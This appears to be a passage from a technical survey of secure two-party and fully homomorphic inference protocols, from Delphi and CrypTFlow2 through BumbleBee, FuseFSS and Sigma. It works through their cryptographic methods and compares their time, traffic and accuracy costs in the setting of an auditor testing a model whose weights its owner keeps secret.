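| Online | The item (3, 5) | The masked item (63, 98) and its share, 54 |

The owner learns nothing about the item from (63, 98), because every possible item could have produced it. For example, the item (10, 20) with the mask (47, 22) also gives (63, 98), and the auditor was just as likely to draw that mask as the one it drew.

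The weights stay hidden for the same reason. The auditor knows (40, 7) and 57, but for any weights there is an owner's mask that fits these numbers. Weights of (1, 1), for example, give 47, and with a mask of 90 the share would again be 57. In terms of the security definition, the simulator can fake either message by drawing random numbers.

Reusing the owner's mask would expose the weights. Suppose the owner used 30 again for a second item, for which the auditor's mask was (41, 7). The auditor's share would then be 2 × 41 + 7 − 30 = 59. The first number of its mask would be 1 higher than for the first item and its share 2 higher, so the auditor would know that the first weight is 2.

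These guarantees hold only if both parties are semi-honest, which every protocol in this section assumes. *SIMC* (2022) points out that a malicious client can extract the whole model from protocols of this type.

Delphi uses the same algebra as MiniONN, where the owner sent encrypted weights to the auditor. In Delphi, the auditor instead sends an encrypted mask and the owner multiplies it by the weights, so the owner can use Gazelle's fast packed multiplication. The online phase of a linear layer needs no encryption, so the owner multiplies ordinary numbers and can do so on a GPU.

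Delphi still uses garbled circuits for ReLU, but the parties prepare those in advance too. The auditor's share, 57, and its mask for the next layer don't depend on the item, so the auditor can obtain the wire labels for both before the audit. During the audit, the owner only has to send the labels for its own share, 54. The auditor then evaluates the circuit, which subtracts the next layer's mask from the ReLU output, as in MiniONN. If that mask is 68, the auditor gets 11 − 68, or 43, and sends it to the owner as the masked input of the next layer.

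With these changes, the online phase for ResNet-32 takes about 13 seconds and 350 MB. This greatly helps a user who wants one answer quickly, but it helps an auditor less because the parties have to repeat the preparation for every test item. Delphi would suit an audit where the preparation can run for days beforehand and the test must fit into an afternoon.

### How many ReLUs a network can lose

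Once the linear layers were fast, ReLU accounted for much of the remaining time and communication. In Gazelle, 10,000 ReLUs took 1.9 seconds and 71 MB of communication, including preprocessing, or about 7.1 kilobytes per ReLU. Squaring a value took about 45 bytes, roughly 150 times less.

Squaring a number takes little computation and communication because it is only a multiplication, and the parties can prepare for it with a simpler kind of Beaver triple, made of shares of a random number a and of a².

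CryptoNets replaced every ReLU with a square. In Delphi, Mishra and colleagues replace only some of them with quadratic functions, and a search program called the planner chooses which. The model owner gives the planner a trained ReLU network and a minimum acceptable accuracy. The planner tries replacing different combinations of layers, retrains the resulting networks, and looks for an efficient one that stays above that minimum. To keep retraining stable, it limits the size of the gradients (the signals that determine each change to the weights) and introduces the quadratic functions gradually.

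On ResNet-32, the most efficient network that the planner found lost less than 2 per cent in accuracy. To test whether the network simply had more ReLUs than it needed, the researchers replaced ReLUs with the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged. Accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent, so the quadratic functions were helping to preserve accuracy. According to the talk's slides, online time was more than 20 times shorter than Gazelle's and traffic about 9 times lower, at about 4 seconds and 70 MB per image.

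Rathee, Rathee and colleagues (2020) take a less favourable view of such replacements, writing in *CrypTFlow2* that approximating ReLU leads to significant losses of accuracy. A 2 per cent loss may not matter for sorting holiday photographs, but two competing models can easily differ by less than that, so an auditor who scored one of them in altered form could rank them in the wrong order.

As with any retrained substitute, the auditor would also have to check that the planned network behaves like the one on sale. This takes a second test on items the owner may see. For audits, a more efficient exact ReLU is therefore more useful than a network with fewer ReLUs.

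### CrypTFlow2: finding the sign without a garbled circuit

Rathee and colleagues designed such a ReLU by replacing the garbled circuit with a protocol that uses oblivious transfer to compare two numbers piece by piece.

The shares from the Delphi example, 57 for the auditor and 54 for the owner, can illustrate the method. Each party splits its share into a multiple of 50 and a remainder, so the auditor has one 50 and a remainder of 7, and the owner has one 50 and a remainder of 4. The hidden number is negative if the total number of 50s is odd, and lies between 0 and 49 if it is even. The parties already hold two 50s, and their remainders add a third if 7 + 4 is at least 50, which is the same as 7 being at least 46. The auditor knows the 7 and the owner knows the 46, so they only need to compare these two numbers.

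Cryptographers call this the millionaires' problem, after two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their fortunes. The numbers are 07 and 46 when written with two digits. The first is smaller if its tens digit is smaller, or if the tens digits are equal and its units digit is smaller.

For the tens digit, the owner writes down an answer for each of the ten digits the auditor might have, with "smaller" for 0 to 3 and "not smaller" for 4 to 9. It scrambles all ten answers with the same random bit and offers them in an oblivious transfer. The auditor takes the answer for 0. It cannot read this answer without the owner's random bit, and the owner doesn't know which answer the auditor took, so the two hold shares of the result. They use the same method to test whether the tens digits are equal and to compare the units digits. Then they combine the shared answers with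 material prepared in the same way as Beaver triples. Here 07 is smaller than 46, so there is no third 50 and the hidden number is not negative. Finally, the parties multiply the hidden number by a shared bit, which is 1 if the number is not negative and 0 if it is.

CrypTFlow2 splits binary numbers into small blocks, for example of 4 bits, which have 16 possible values each. For 32-bit numbers, one ReLU takes 3,298 bits of traffic instead of 32,256 with a garbled circuit, but the parties exchange 7 rounds of messages instead of 2. Each round adds delay on a slow connection, though all the ReLUs in a layer can share the same rounds.

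Rathee and colleagues also found an exact way to remove the surplus digits after a multiplication. Suppose the parties want to drop the last digit of 37, which they hold as shares of 49 and 88. If each drops the last digit of its own share, the results, 4 and 8, add up to 12 instead of 3. To correct this, they must subtract 10, because 49 + 88 is over 100, and add 1, because the dropped digits, 9 + 8, add up to more than 10. CrypTFlow2 computes both corrections with its comparison protocol. Several earlier systems approximated this step, so their results could differ unpredictably from those of the same network run without the secure protocol.

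CrypTFlow2's output matches an ordinary run of the fixed-point network bit for bit. If the auditor and the owner later dispute a score, they can therefore rerun some published items without cryptography and should get exactly the same answers. However, the owner's customers may be using a higher-precision version of the model, and the score does not reflect any difference between the two versions.

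These improvements made much larger networks possible. Earlier two-party systems had only been run on small images, such as those in MNIST and CIFAR. Rathee and colleagues ran networks for ImageNet, where images are typically 224 × 224 pixels, and completed SqueezeNet, a compact network, in under a minute. They were also the first to run ResNet50 with two-party secure inference. On the smaller CIFAR networks, they report running 20 to 30 times faster than Delphi, the best previous system, with about a tenth of the traffic.

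CrypTFlow2 has two versions, one that uses homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and one that uses oblivious transfer. The homomorphic encryption version was always faster over a long-distance connection, but on a local network the better choice depended on the model.

### Cheetah: multiplying polynomials

The encryption-based version of CrypTFlow2 still had to rotate ciphertexts. *Cheetah* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) computes linear layers without any rotations. The encryption schemes used here encrypt polynomials, and the slots that Gazelle uses result from a conversion. Cheetah skips the conversion and writes the numbers directly into the polynomial's coefficients.

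In the small layer, the auditor writes its item (3, 5) as the polynomial 3 + 5t and encrypts it. The owner writes its weights (2, 1) in reverse order, as 1 + 2t, and multiplies:

(3 + 5t)(1 + 2t) = 3 + 11t + 10t².

The coefficient of t is 11, the correct output. Because the weights are reversed, the two products that contain t exactly once, 3 × 2t and 5t × 1, are the ones the output needs. Multiplying the polynomials adds these products together, so the owner doesn't have to rotate anything. With longer polynomials, the owner can compute several outputs at once by spacing the weights so that the results are the coefficients of different powers of t. The method also suits convolutions, because multiplying two polynomials is a kind of convolution.

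The other coefficients would reveal the weights. The auditor knows its item, so if it saw the 3 and the 10, it could divide them by 3 and 5 to find the weights 1 and 2. The owner therefore extracts only the coefficient it needs, masks it with a random number as in Gazelle, and returns the masked value.

Dropping the slots also lets Cheetah use numbers that wrap around at a power of two, which suits computers and comparison protocols best. Slots work only if the numbers wrap around at a prime of a special form, but coefficients work with a power of two. Cheetah can therefore combine encrypted linear layers with a ReLU that needs less traffic. In CrypTFlow2, a ReLU on 32-bit numbers takes 3,298 bits of traffic with a power-of-two modulus and 5,288 with a general one.

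Huang and colleagues then reduced the cost of ReLU itself with a newer kind of oblivious transfer. In the older kind, the parties send at least λ bits for each transfer, where λ is the security level, usually 128. In the newer kind, they exchange a small amount of data once, and each expands it on its own computer into millions of random transfers that they can use later. The formula for CrypTFlow2's traffic shows how much this can save. A ReLU on numbers of ℓ bits takes less than

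λℓ + 18ℓ bits.

With λ = 128, the first term makes up 128 of every 146 bits, and the newer transfers remove nearly all of it. The parties must do extra computation for the expansion, which is worthwhile on a slow connection.

Cheetah is slightly less exact than CrypTFlow2. When the parties drop surplus digits, they still make the large correction for shares that wrapped around, but they skip the small one for the dropped digits. In the example with 49 and 88, the result would be 2 instead of 3. With the number of digits used in practice, an error of one unit in the last place is tiny, and it could change an answer only where the network's two highest scores were almost tied. An auditor could accept this much more easily than a retrained network, though a rerun in the open might no longer match bit for bit. BumbleBee later adapted Cheetah's approach to transformers.

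### Time and traffic for one image

The table shows the main results for a single image. The times and traffic for CrypTFlow2 are calculated from Huang and colleagues' statement that Cheetah runs ResNet50 5.6 times faster than CrypTFlow2 and sends 12.9 times less data.

| Protocol | Network and images | Online phase | Total | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gazelle | MiniONN's network, CIFAR-10 | 3.56 s, 296 MB | 12.9 s, 1.24 GB | Local |
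| Delphi, all ReLU | ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | about 13 s, 350 MB | Preprocessing is extra | Two cloud regions |
| Delphi, some quadratics | ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | about 4 s, 70 MB | Preprocessing is extra | Two cloud regions |
| CrypTFlow2 | ResNet50, ImageNet | Not separated | about 14 min, 30 GB | Long-distance |
| Cheetah | ResNet50, ImageNet | Not separated | under 2.5 min, 2.3 GB | Long-distance |

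The rows differ too much to be read as a ranking. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR picture, and ResNet50 is far larger than the networks in the first three rows. Gazelle ran between two machines in the same data centre, where messages arrive with almost no delay. Delphi's figures leave out the preparation that each image requires, and the network in the third row has been changed from the one the owner trained. Only the last two rows can be compared directly, because Huang and colleagues compared the two systems on the same network.

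*High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) cites Panther and SecONNds, two 2025 successors to Cheetah. SecONNds is built for ImageNet networks.

None of these figures includes savings from large batches like those CryptoNets offered, so the time and traffic for an audit grow in proportion to the number of items. The usual ImageNet test uses 50,000 images. At 2.5 minutes and 2.3 GB per image, Cheetah would need about 87 days and 115 terabytes, while CrypTFlow2 would need some 16 months and 1,500 terabytes. More machines would shorten the time but would not reduce the traffic. An auditor could reduce both by testing a random sample. With 1,000 images, Cheetah would need about 42 hours and 2.3 terabytes. For a model that answers 90 per cent of the items correctly, the score on that sample would usually fall within about 2 percentage points of the score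 on the full set.

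## Iron, BOLT and BumbleBee: two-party protocols for transformers

Cheetah needed 2.3 GB of traffic to classify one photograph, and transformers at first needed far more. Lu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a single run of BERT-base, a 12-layer text classifier with about 110 million parameters, took up to 90 GB, and a 12-layer vision transformer took about 262 GB for one image. Three protocols, Iron (2022), BOLT (2024) and BumbleBee (2025), reduced the traffic for BERT-base to about 6 GB. BumbleBee also ran LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. All three protocols, like their successors Nimbus, BLB and EncFormer, assume semi-honest parties and let the auditor learn the model's architecture.

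### What a transformer adds

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up each token in a table with a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Ordinarily, this means reading one row per token. In an audit, the model owner holds the table and would learn the auditor's question if it saw which rows were needed. The auditor therefore enters each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's position, and the parties multiply this hidden list by the whole table. For GPT-2, the table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers.

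Each layer then multiplies the token values by three weight matrices to get the queries Q, keys K and values V, and combines them in a step called attention:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of each query. The owner knows the weights, so it can multiply its own share by them without help, and only the auditor's share needs encryption. Neither party knows Q or K, however. Multiplying two hidden matrices leaves two mixed terms, just as multiplying two hidden numbers does, and the parties need an encrypted multiplication for each.

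The nonlinear functions are also harder than ReLU, which takes one comparison. GELU is usually computed as

GELU(x) = 0.5x (1 + tanh(√(2/π) (x + 0.044715x³))),

and LLaMA uses SiLU, which has a similar curve. Softmax needs exponentials, and layer normalisation subtracts the average from a list of values and divides by a measure of their spread.

A classifier answers after one pass through its layers. A language model runs all its layers once for each token, adding that token to the text before generating the next. A multiple-choice question answered with a single letter therefore takes one pass, while a written answer of 200 tokens takes 200. The amount of computation an audit needs under these protocols depends on the format of the questions as well as their number.

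### Iron and BOLT

Iron (Hao et al., 2022) encodes matrices in the coefficients of encrypted polynomials, as Cheetah does, and uses existing protocols based on oblivious transfer for the nonlinear functions. Das and colleagues class it as exact. Iron took about 34 minutes and 76.5 GB to run BERT-base on 128 tokens.

Pang and colleagues published BOLT in 2024. It replaces GELU between −2.7 and 2.7 with a degree-4 polynomial. When Lu and colleagues ran its code on their own machines, the same task took 8.89 minutes and 59.6 GB.

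BumbleBee attributes BOLT's heavy traffic to several causes. BOLT's matrix products use numbers that wrap around at a prime, while its nonlinear protocols use ones that wrap around at a power of two, so the parties have to keep converting between them. BOLT also multiplies hidden numbers by oblivious transfer, which takes five to six times more traffic than homomorphic encryption, and it uses an older kind of oblivious transfer that Cheetah had already replaced.

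### Compressing the matrix products

BumbleBee starts from the same polynomial multiplication as Cheetah and Iron. In that method, only some coefficients of the product are useful, but the owner has to send back the whole encrypted polynomial. To multiply a 16 × 768 matrix by a 768 × 3,072 matrix, a typical size in a transformer, the parties exchange about 25 MB of ciphertexts. A model needs hundreds of such products.

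Lu and colleagues clear out the useless coefficients and merge the ciphertexts. Suppose the owner has computed an encryption of

11 + 3t + 27t² + 10t³,

where only 11 and 27 are useful. Without decrypting it, the owner can replace t with −t, which gives 11 − 3t + 27t² − 10t³. Adding the two versions cancels the odd powers and leaves 22 + 54t², and halving this gives 11 + 27t². The owner cleans a second ciphertext in the same way, leaving, say, 8 + 6t². It multiplies this by t to move the numbers into the empty places, and adds the two:

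11 + 8t + 27t² + 6t³.

One ciphertext now holds all four useful numbers. Further rounds with similar substitutions create wider gaps, so more ciphertexts fit into one. When the useful coefficients are 64 places apart, 64 ciphertexts combine into one.

An older compression method picks out the useful coefficients one at a time. It saves as much traffic, but the extra computation takes longer than sending the uncompressed ciphertexts would. The table gives the figures for multiplying a 128 × 768 matrix by a 768 × 768 matrix over a 1 Gbps connection.

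| Method | Traffic | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious transfer | 18.41 GB | 160 s |
| Encryption, no compression | 30.16 MB | 0.66 s |
| Encryption, coefficients picked one at a time | 5.02 MB | 7.07 s |
| BumbleBee | 5.02 MB | 0.51 s |

### Staying with one kind of number

BumbleBee's secret shares are always integers modulo a power of two, so the parties avoid BOLT's conversions to and from a prime modulus. The modulus is normally 2⁶⁴, but to save traffic the parties switch to 2³² for GELU and SiLU, and in the smaller models also for the exponentials in softmax. A power-of-two modulus makes it harder to multiply two long lists entry by entry, as layer normalisation and GELU require, because the efficient method packs the entries into the slots of a ciphertext, and slots require a prime modulus.

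BumbleBee gets around this by scaling one number up before multiplying and scaling the result back down. Suppose the parties want 37 × 25 modulo 100 and the encryption works modulo the prime 10,007. One party multiplies 37 by 10,007/100 and rounds to get 3,703. Multiplying that by 25 modulo 10,007 gives 2,512. Multiplying by 100/10,007 scales this back down to about 25.1, which rounds to 25. This is correct, since 37 × 25 = 925, which is 25 modulo 100.

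When the parties split the product into shares, rounding may shift it by one unit in the last place. Lu and colleagues find that this doesn't affect overall accuracy, because the parties drop the surplus digits after a multiplication anyway. If this error is allowed, the random mask that hides the product needs no extra safety margin, so the prime can have about 128 bits instead of 168. This makes the multiplication about 1.3 times faster.

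### Approximating GELU and softmax

GELU is almost flat for very negative numbers and almost equal to x for large positive ones. BumbleBee therefore approximates it in four pieces:

| Range of x | Approximation |
|---|---|
| Below −5 | A constant very close to 0 |
| −5 to −1.97 | A polynomial of degree 3 |
| −1.97 to 3 | A polynomial of degree 6 |
| Above 3 | x, less a tiny constant |

Between −5 and 3, the result is within about 0.015 of the true value. Neither party may learn which piece applies to the hidden number x, since that would reveal its approximate size. They therefore compute both polynomials every time, compare x with the three boundaries, and use the hidden comparison results to select the right piece.

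Several shortcuts make this more efficient. Lu and colleagues chose polynomials that nearly agree around −1.97, so picking the wrong one for −1.98 adds little error, and the comparison can ignore the last digits. The parties make all three comparisons with one set of oblivious transfers, which cuts the computing time for GELU by about 35 per cent. They build the polynomials mostly from squares, because squaring a hidden number takes half the work of multiplying two different ones. For about a million GELUs, BumbleBee took 3.95 seconds and 0.4 GB of communication, compared with 33.4 seconds and 3.85 GB for BOLT.

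For softmax, the parties first find the largest value in each row and subtract it from the others, which doesn't change the result. Every number that goes into the exponential is then zero or negative. BumbleBee uses

eˣ ≈ (1 + x/64)⁶⁴

for x between −14 and 0, and sets the result to 0 below −14, where the true value is too small for the fixed-point format to represent. The parties can compute the 64th power with six squarings. For x = −1, the formula gives 0.365, while the true value is 0.368.

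Several papers call softmax the bottleneck in private transformer inference. Lu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the order of operations in the programs. Ordinary code divides every value in a row by the row's total. In a cryptographic protocol, it is much more efficient to compute the reciprocal of the total once per row and multiply each value by it.

### Running GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B

Lu and colleagues ran the two parties on separate cloud machines, each with 64 virtual processor cores, 256 GB of memory and no GPUs. The connection carried 1 gigabit per second in each direction, with a ping time of 0.5 milliseconds. Their times include sending the data but not loading the model from disk. Iron's figures in the table come from its own paper.

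| Model and input | System | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | Iron | about 34 min | 76.5 GB |
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | BOLT | 8.89 min | 59.61 GB |
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | BumbleBee | 2.55 min | 6.40 GB |
| BERT-large, 128 tokens | BumbleBee | 6.19 min | 16.37 GB |
| GPT2-base, 128 tokens | BumbleBee | 3.06 min | 6.61 GB |
| LLaMA-7B, 8 tokens | BumbleBee | 7.96 min | 6.27 GB |

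GPT-2 and LLaMA each produced one token. PUMA, a three-party protocol, ran BERT-base slightly faster, in 2.19 minutes, but to use it, an auditor and an owner would have to find a third party that colludes with neither.

The LLaMA result used an 8-token prompt, which is shorter than almost any exam question. SiLU and entry-by-entry multiplications produced nearly two thirds of the traffic, and the number of both grows with the length of the prompt. A question of ordinary length would therefore generate much more than 6.27 GB of traffic.

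Matrix products took most of the time, the reverse of the usual pattern in secure inference. Lu and colleagues put their share at 70 to 95 per cent, but the times they list add up to less, about 56 per cent of the total for GPT-2 and 70 per cent for LLaMA-7B. Multiplying by LLaMA's weight matrices alone took 316 of 478 seconds. Sending 6.27 GB at 1 gigabit per second takes less than a minute, so a faster connection would not have helped much. Lu and colleagues suggest using GPUs for the compression step, since other researchers have used them to speed up the same kind of encrypted operation by up to 100 times.

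On a slower connection, with 400 megabits per second and a 4-millisecond ping, BERT-base took 4.86 minutes with BumbleBee and 16.9 minutes with BOLT. An auditor on another continent would face much longer delays, perhaps 100 milliseconds for each exchange of messages. The added time would depend on the number of exchanges. Das and colleagues note that this number is available only for BumbleBee's separate components, not for a whole run.

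### How much the approximations change a score

To see whether the approximations matter, Lu and colleagues ran whole test sets through the protocol rather than a simulation of it, and did not retrain the models. They ran BERT-base on three language tests (RTE, QNLI and CoLA) and ViT-base, a vision transformer, on ImageNet.

| Test | Items | Ordinary run | BumbleBee |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 277 | 70.04% | 70.04% |
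| QNLI (accuracy) | 1,000 | 90.30% | 90.20% |
| CoLA (correlation, at most 1) | 1,043 | 0.6157 | 0.6082 |
| ImageNet (accuracy) | 1,000 | 73.17% | 72.57% |

These differences are small enough for most audits, though they could reverse the ranking of two closely matched models. On QNLI, the score changed by the equivalent of one answer in a thousand, far less than it would vary by chance with a different thousand questions.

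The tests cover only classification and leave out LLaMA-7B. When a model generates a long answer, each token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so one changed token may make the rest of the answer differ from the original, even if both are equally good.

Approximations can be very inaccurate in systems that use only homomorphic encryption. *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested the nonlinear functions of one such system, NEXUS, and found relative errors of up to 297 per cent. They say these errors significantly affect the model's accuracy and that it would need extensive retraining.

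### Nimbus, BLB and EncFormer

Nimbus (2024) returns to MiniONN's division of labour, in which the auditor does the multiplying on the owner's encrypted weights, but it arranges the weights differently. Take a layer with two outputs, whose weights are (2, 1) and (4, 3). The owner encrypts the two weights for the first input as 2 + 4t and the two for the second as 1 + 3t. If the auditor's share is (3, 5), it computes

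3(2 + 4t) + 5(1 + 3t) = 11 + 27t.

Both coefficients are useful, so the auditor does not need to remove either. It masks the result and returns it to the owner for decryption. Li and colleagues report that Nimbus ran BERT-base 2.7 to 4.7 times faster than BumbleBee, depending on the network, with 60 per cent less traffic.

The auditor needs a powerful machine for this, though Li and colleagues point out that earlier protocols were also designed for a client with about 64 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. The auditor also keeps a complete encrypted copy of the model on disk. An owner who refuses to hand over its weights may object to that too, because anyone who stole the key or broke the encryption could read the copy.

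Nimbus also uses simpler polynomials for GELU and softmax. Li and colleagues noticed that the inputs to these functions cluster around certain values, so they made the polynomials accurate there and accepted larger errors for rare inputs. The average accuracy loss of 0.08 per cent therefore applies to ordinary text and could be larger on the unusual prompts that auditors often choose.

*Breaking the Layer Barrier* presents BLB, a system that reduces the traffic caused by converting between ciphertexts and shares. Xu and colleagues found that over 80 per cent of BumbleBee's traffic came from these conversions and from removing surplus digits after multiplications. BLB splits each layer into its basic operations and keeps runs of additions and multiplications encrypted. For example, the end of layer normalisation, the matrix product after it and the start of GELU form one run, so the parties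 convert once instead of several times.

Longer runs of multiplications need an encryption scheme that can control the size of the numbers. In the scheme that earlier hybrid systems mostly used, the number of fractional digits doubles with every squaring. BLB uses CKKS, which can remove the surplus digits without decrypting the numbers. Xu and colleagues also designed a new conversion from CKKS to shares, because they found that the masks in an earlier conversion did not properly hide the results. BLB sent half as much data as BumbleBee and 1/21 as much as BOLT. With GPUs running the encrypted computation, it was 1.8 times faster than BumbleBee and 13 times faster than BOLT.

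*EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the conversions further. Each slot in CKKS can hold a complex number, but earlier conversions used only the real part. EncFormer puts a second value in the imaginary part, which halves the data the parties exchange at each conversion. It also arranges the results of each encrypted step in the order the next one needs. On average, it ran 2.1 times faster than BumbleBee and 1.3 times faster than BLB, and cut online traffic for the share-based part by factors of 2.6 and 1.4, respectively. Accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary run on three selected language tests.

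All these gains were measured on small models. Li and colleagues ran BERT-base. Xu and colleagues ran BERT-base, BERT-large and GPT2-base, as did Zhu and colleagues. BERT-large, the largest of these, has about 340 million parameters, a twentieth as many as LLaMA-7B. Most of LLaMA-7B's running time went to weight matrices, so a method that mainly saves conversions may help it less than it helps GPT-2.

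### Comparing the systems

Multiplying the published speed-ups together would be a mistake. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs of their 62 systems on eight points, such as the security assumptions, the type of model and the costs included. Only one pair matched on all eight, and in that pair one team had reimplemented the other's system. BOLT and BumbleBee match on six. The other two are unclear, because Pang and colleagues do not state whether their times are averages over a batch, and the number of message rounds for a full BumbleBee run is missing. No speed-up reported across the 62 systems came from better cryptography alone, because changes in the model, the hardware or the method of counting always contributed.

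Independent runs under the same conditions are more informative. In *SoK*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier systems could be reproduced and remeasured representative ones under standard settings. They used the results to recommend protocols for different kinds of deployment.

*FuseFSS* reports another attempt, on CPUs with 128 tokens. BERT took 290 seconds with BumbleBee. With BOLT, it took 295 seconds for one party and 354 for the other. BumbleBee was therefore at most slightly faster, whereas Lu and colleagues had found it three times faster. BOLT's traffic was 58 GB, close to their figure. Sending that much data in one direction at 1 gigabit per second takes about eight minutes, so BOLT's speed depends heavily on the connection, and a faster connection in this test could account for much of the difference from Lu and colleagues' result. GPT-2 took 287 seconds with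 BumbleBee. An attempt to run BumbleBee on a GPU failed because of a software incompatibility.

BumbleBee has not been run on a model with more than about 7 billion parameters, so its speed on larger models can only be projected. Das and colleagues estimate that it would take about 2.3 hours per token for a model with 70 billion parameters. They start from 832 seconds per token for LLaMA-7B, well above the 478 seconds that Lu and colleagues report. Because of this difference and the tenfold jump in model size, the estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, but even a tenth of that time would be too slow for long written answers.

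To run larger models faster, researchers have mostly either added a dealer or done all the computation under encryption. Sigma, which uses a dealer, ran a model with 13 billion parameters in 2024, still the largest conventional model that Das and colleagues found fully protected. In a separate *SoK*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) count 20 systems that have run language models using only CKKS encryption. The largest of these models has 8 billion parameters.

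## Llama-size models on GPUs: dealer-assisted and fully encrypted inference

BumbleBee took almost eight minutes to run LLaMA-7B on an 8-token prompt. Two other approaches can run models with 8 billion parameters in seconds, on longer prompts. In the first, a dealer prepares keys in advance, and the auditor and the owner then run the model together on GPUs. In the second, the owner runs the whole model on encrypted data, and the auditor only encrypts the question and decrypts the result.

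### Function secret sharing

The protocols described so far give the parties shares of a hidden value, while function secret sharing gives them shares of a function and lets both see a masked version of the value. The dealer draws a random mask r beforehand and gives each party a share of it. When the computation reaches the hidden value x, the parties reveal x + r, which looks random to both.

Suppose the two parties compute modulo 100, the hidden value is 37 and the mask is 82. Both parties see the sum modulo 100, which is 19. To compute ReLU, they need to know whether the hidden value is negative, and the numbers 50 to 99 represent negative values. Adding the mask moves the non-negative values, 0 to 49, to 82 to 99 and 0 to 31. The hidden value is non-negative exactly when the number they see is in one of those two ranges. The dealer knows the ranges, but the parties must not learn them,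 because the ranges would reveal the mask.

The dealer splits the test into two keys. In the simplest version, each key is a list of 100 bits. The dealer fills one party's list at random, copies it for the other party, and flips the copy's bits at positions 82 to 99 and 0 to 31. Each party looks up position 19 in its own list. The two bits differ, so the hidden value is not negative. If the hidden value had been 97, which stands for −3, the parties would have looked up position 79, where the lists agree. Each party sees only its own bit, so neither learns the answer. The two bits serve as shares of the answer in the next step.

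For 64-bit numbers, such a list would be too long to store. Practical systems instead use compact keys, whose length grows with the number of bits, and a party can compute any entry of its list from its key. The parties exchange messages only to reveal the masked value. The comparison itself needs no communication, whereas a 32-bit ReLU in CrypTFlow2 takes seven rounds.

The dealer builds the shifted ranges into each key, so a key works with only one mask. The parties cannot safely reuse a mask, so every comparison in every test item needs a new key.

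Sigma (2024) applied this method to transformers on GPUs, with a hand-written protocol for each nonlinear function. *FuseFSS* replaces these protocols with a compiler that turns a short description of any such function into two sets of keys. The parties use one set to perform all the comparisons and the other to get shares of the polynomial coefficients that apply to the hidden value. For GELU, they then compute one polynomial, whereas in BumbleBee they compute every piece of the function and select the right one afterwards.

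A key's size can also leak information. In the example, the mask split the range from 0 to 49 in two, but another mask might have left it whole. If a split made the key longer, the key's length would reveal something about the mask. FuseFSS therefore pads the keys to a fixed size, which increased the time for one GELU layer from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds in a test.

### Sigma and FuseFSS on 8 billion parameters

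The table gives results from *FuseFSS*, including its own reruns of Sigma. Each party had one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU with 96 GB of memory.

| Model and input | System | Online time | Key generation | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | Sigma | 1.61 s | 1.32 s | 18.1 GB |
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | FuseFSS | 1.15 s | 1.08 s | 13.7 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 16 tokens | FuseFSS | 6.2 s | 4.3 s | 83 GB |
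| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 64 tokens | Sigma | 12.5 s | 7.3 s | 175 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 64 tokens | FuseFSS | 10.6 s | 6.6 s | 160 GB |

The compiler helps less on the larger model because it speeds up only the nonlinear functions. Most of the improvement over BumbleBee had already come from the dealer and the GPUs. In tests with BERT and GPT models, FuseFSS scored within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary runs, but these tests did not include LLaMA.

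An auditor and an owner in different places would need more than 10.6 seconds. In the BERT-base run, which took 1.15 seconds, the parties exchanged 0.89 GB in 0.13 seconds, far faster than most networks allow. *FuseFSS* projects that the same run would take 3.4 seconds on a local network and 9.9 seconds over a longer connection.

The keys are a greater obstacle. Sending the 160 GB of keys at 1 gigabit per second takes about 21 minutes, over a hundred times as long as the run, and each further question needs another 160 GB. The dealer could avoid this delay by working in the same data centre as the parties or by delivering the keys on disks.

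### Secret weights and the choice of dealer

*FuseFSS* describes a user who splits a private question between two servers, and it treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise. In an audit, the two parties would be the auditor and the owner, and the protocol would have to hide the weights as well as the test data. The nonlinear functions can stay as they are, because they work only on shares of the values between layers.

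The linear layers need Beaver triples made of matrices. The dealer draws random matrices A and B and gives the parties shares of A, B and AB. To multiply the values X from the test item by the weights W, the parties reveal X − A and W − B, then compute shares of XW as they would for single numbers. At eight bytes per number, the masked weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 64 GB. The owner can send them once for the whole audit if the dealer reuses B and draws a new A for every item.

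The dealer knows every mask. If it gave B to the auditor, the auditor could add B to W − B and obtain the whole model. If it gave A to the owner, the owner could recover the hidden values of the test items. This arrangement is still less risky for the owner than handing its weights to a third party, because leaking them requires both the dealer's masks and the auditor's records. The dealer can delete the masks once it has delivered the keys.

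*FuseFSS* calls the dealer "conceptual" and does not propose anyone for the role. A government testing institute or a standards body might be suitable if it had no stake in the score and was not running the audit. A cloud company would be a poor choice if the model owner were one of its large customers. The parties could also generate the keys together without a dealer, but this would take far longer than the 6.6 seconds in the table.

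Both Sigma and FuseFSS assume semi-honest parties, although SHARK (2025) extends the method to malicious ones.

### Running the whole model under encryption

Fully homomorphic inference needs no dealer. The auditor creates a secret key, which it keeps, and a set of evaluation keys, which it sends to the owner. The evaluation keys let the owner multiply and rotate ciphertexts without decrypting them. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that these keys take up 10 to 50 GB. The auditor sends them once, and the owner reuses them for every item. The owner's weights stay unencrypted on its own machines.

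This arrangement does not automatically protect the whole model. In Fan and colleagues' system, the auditor's side looks up each token's row of numbers before encrypting it, so the auditor would need the owner's token table, which contains about half a billion weights in Llama-3-8B. Fan and colleagues state that they do not try to protect the weights, and the noise in the returned ciphertexts can leak more information about the weights. An owner with a secret model could keep the table and look up the tokens under encryption, but this would take more computation.

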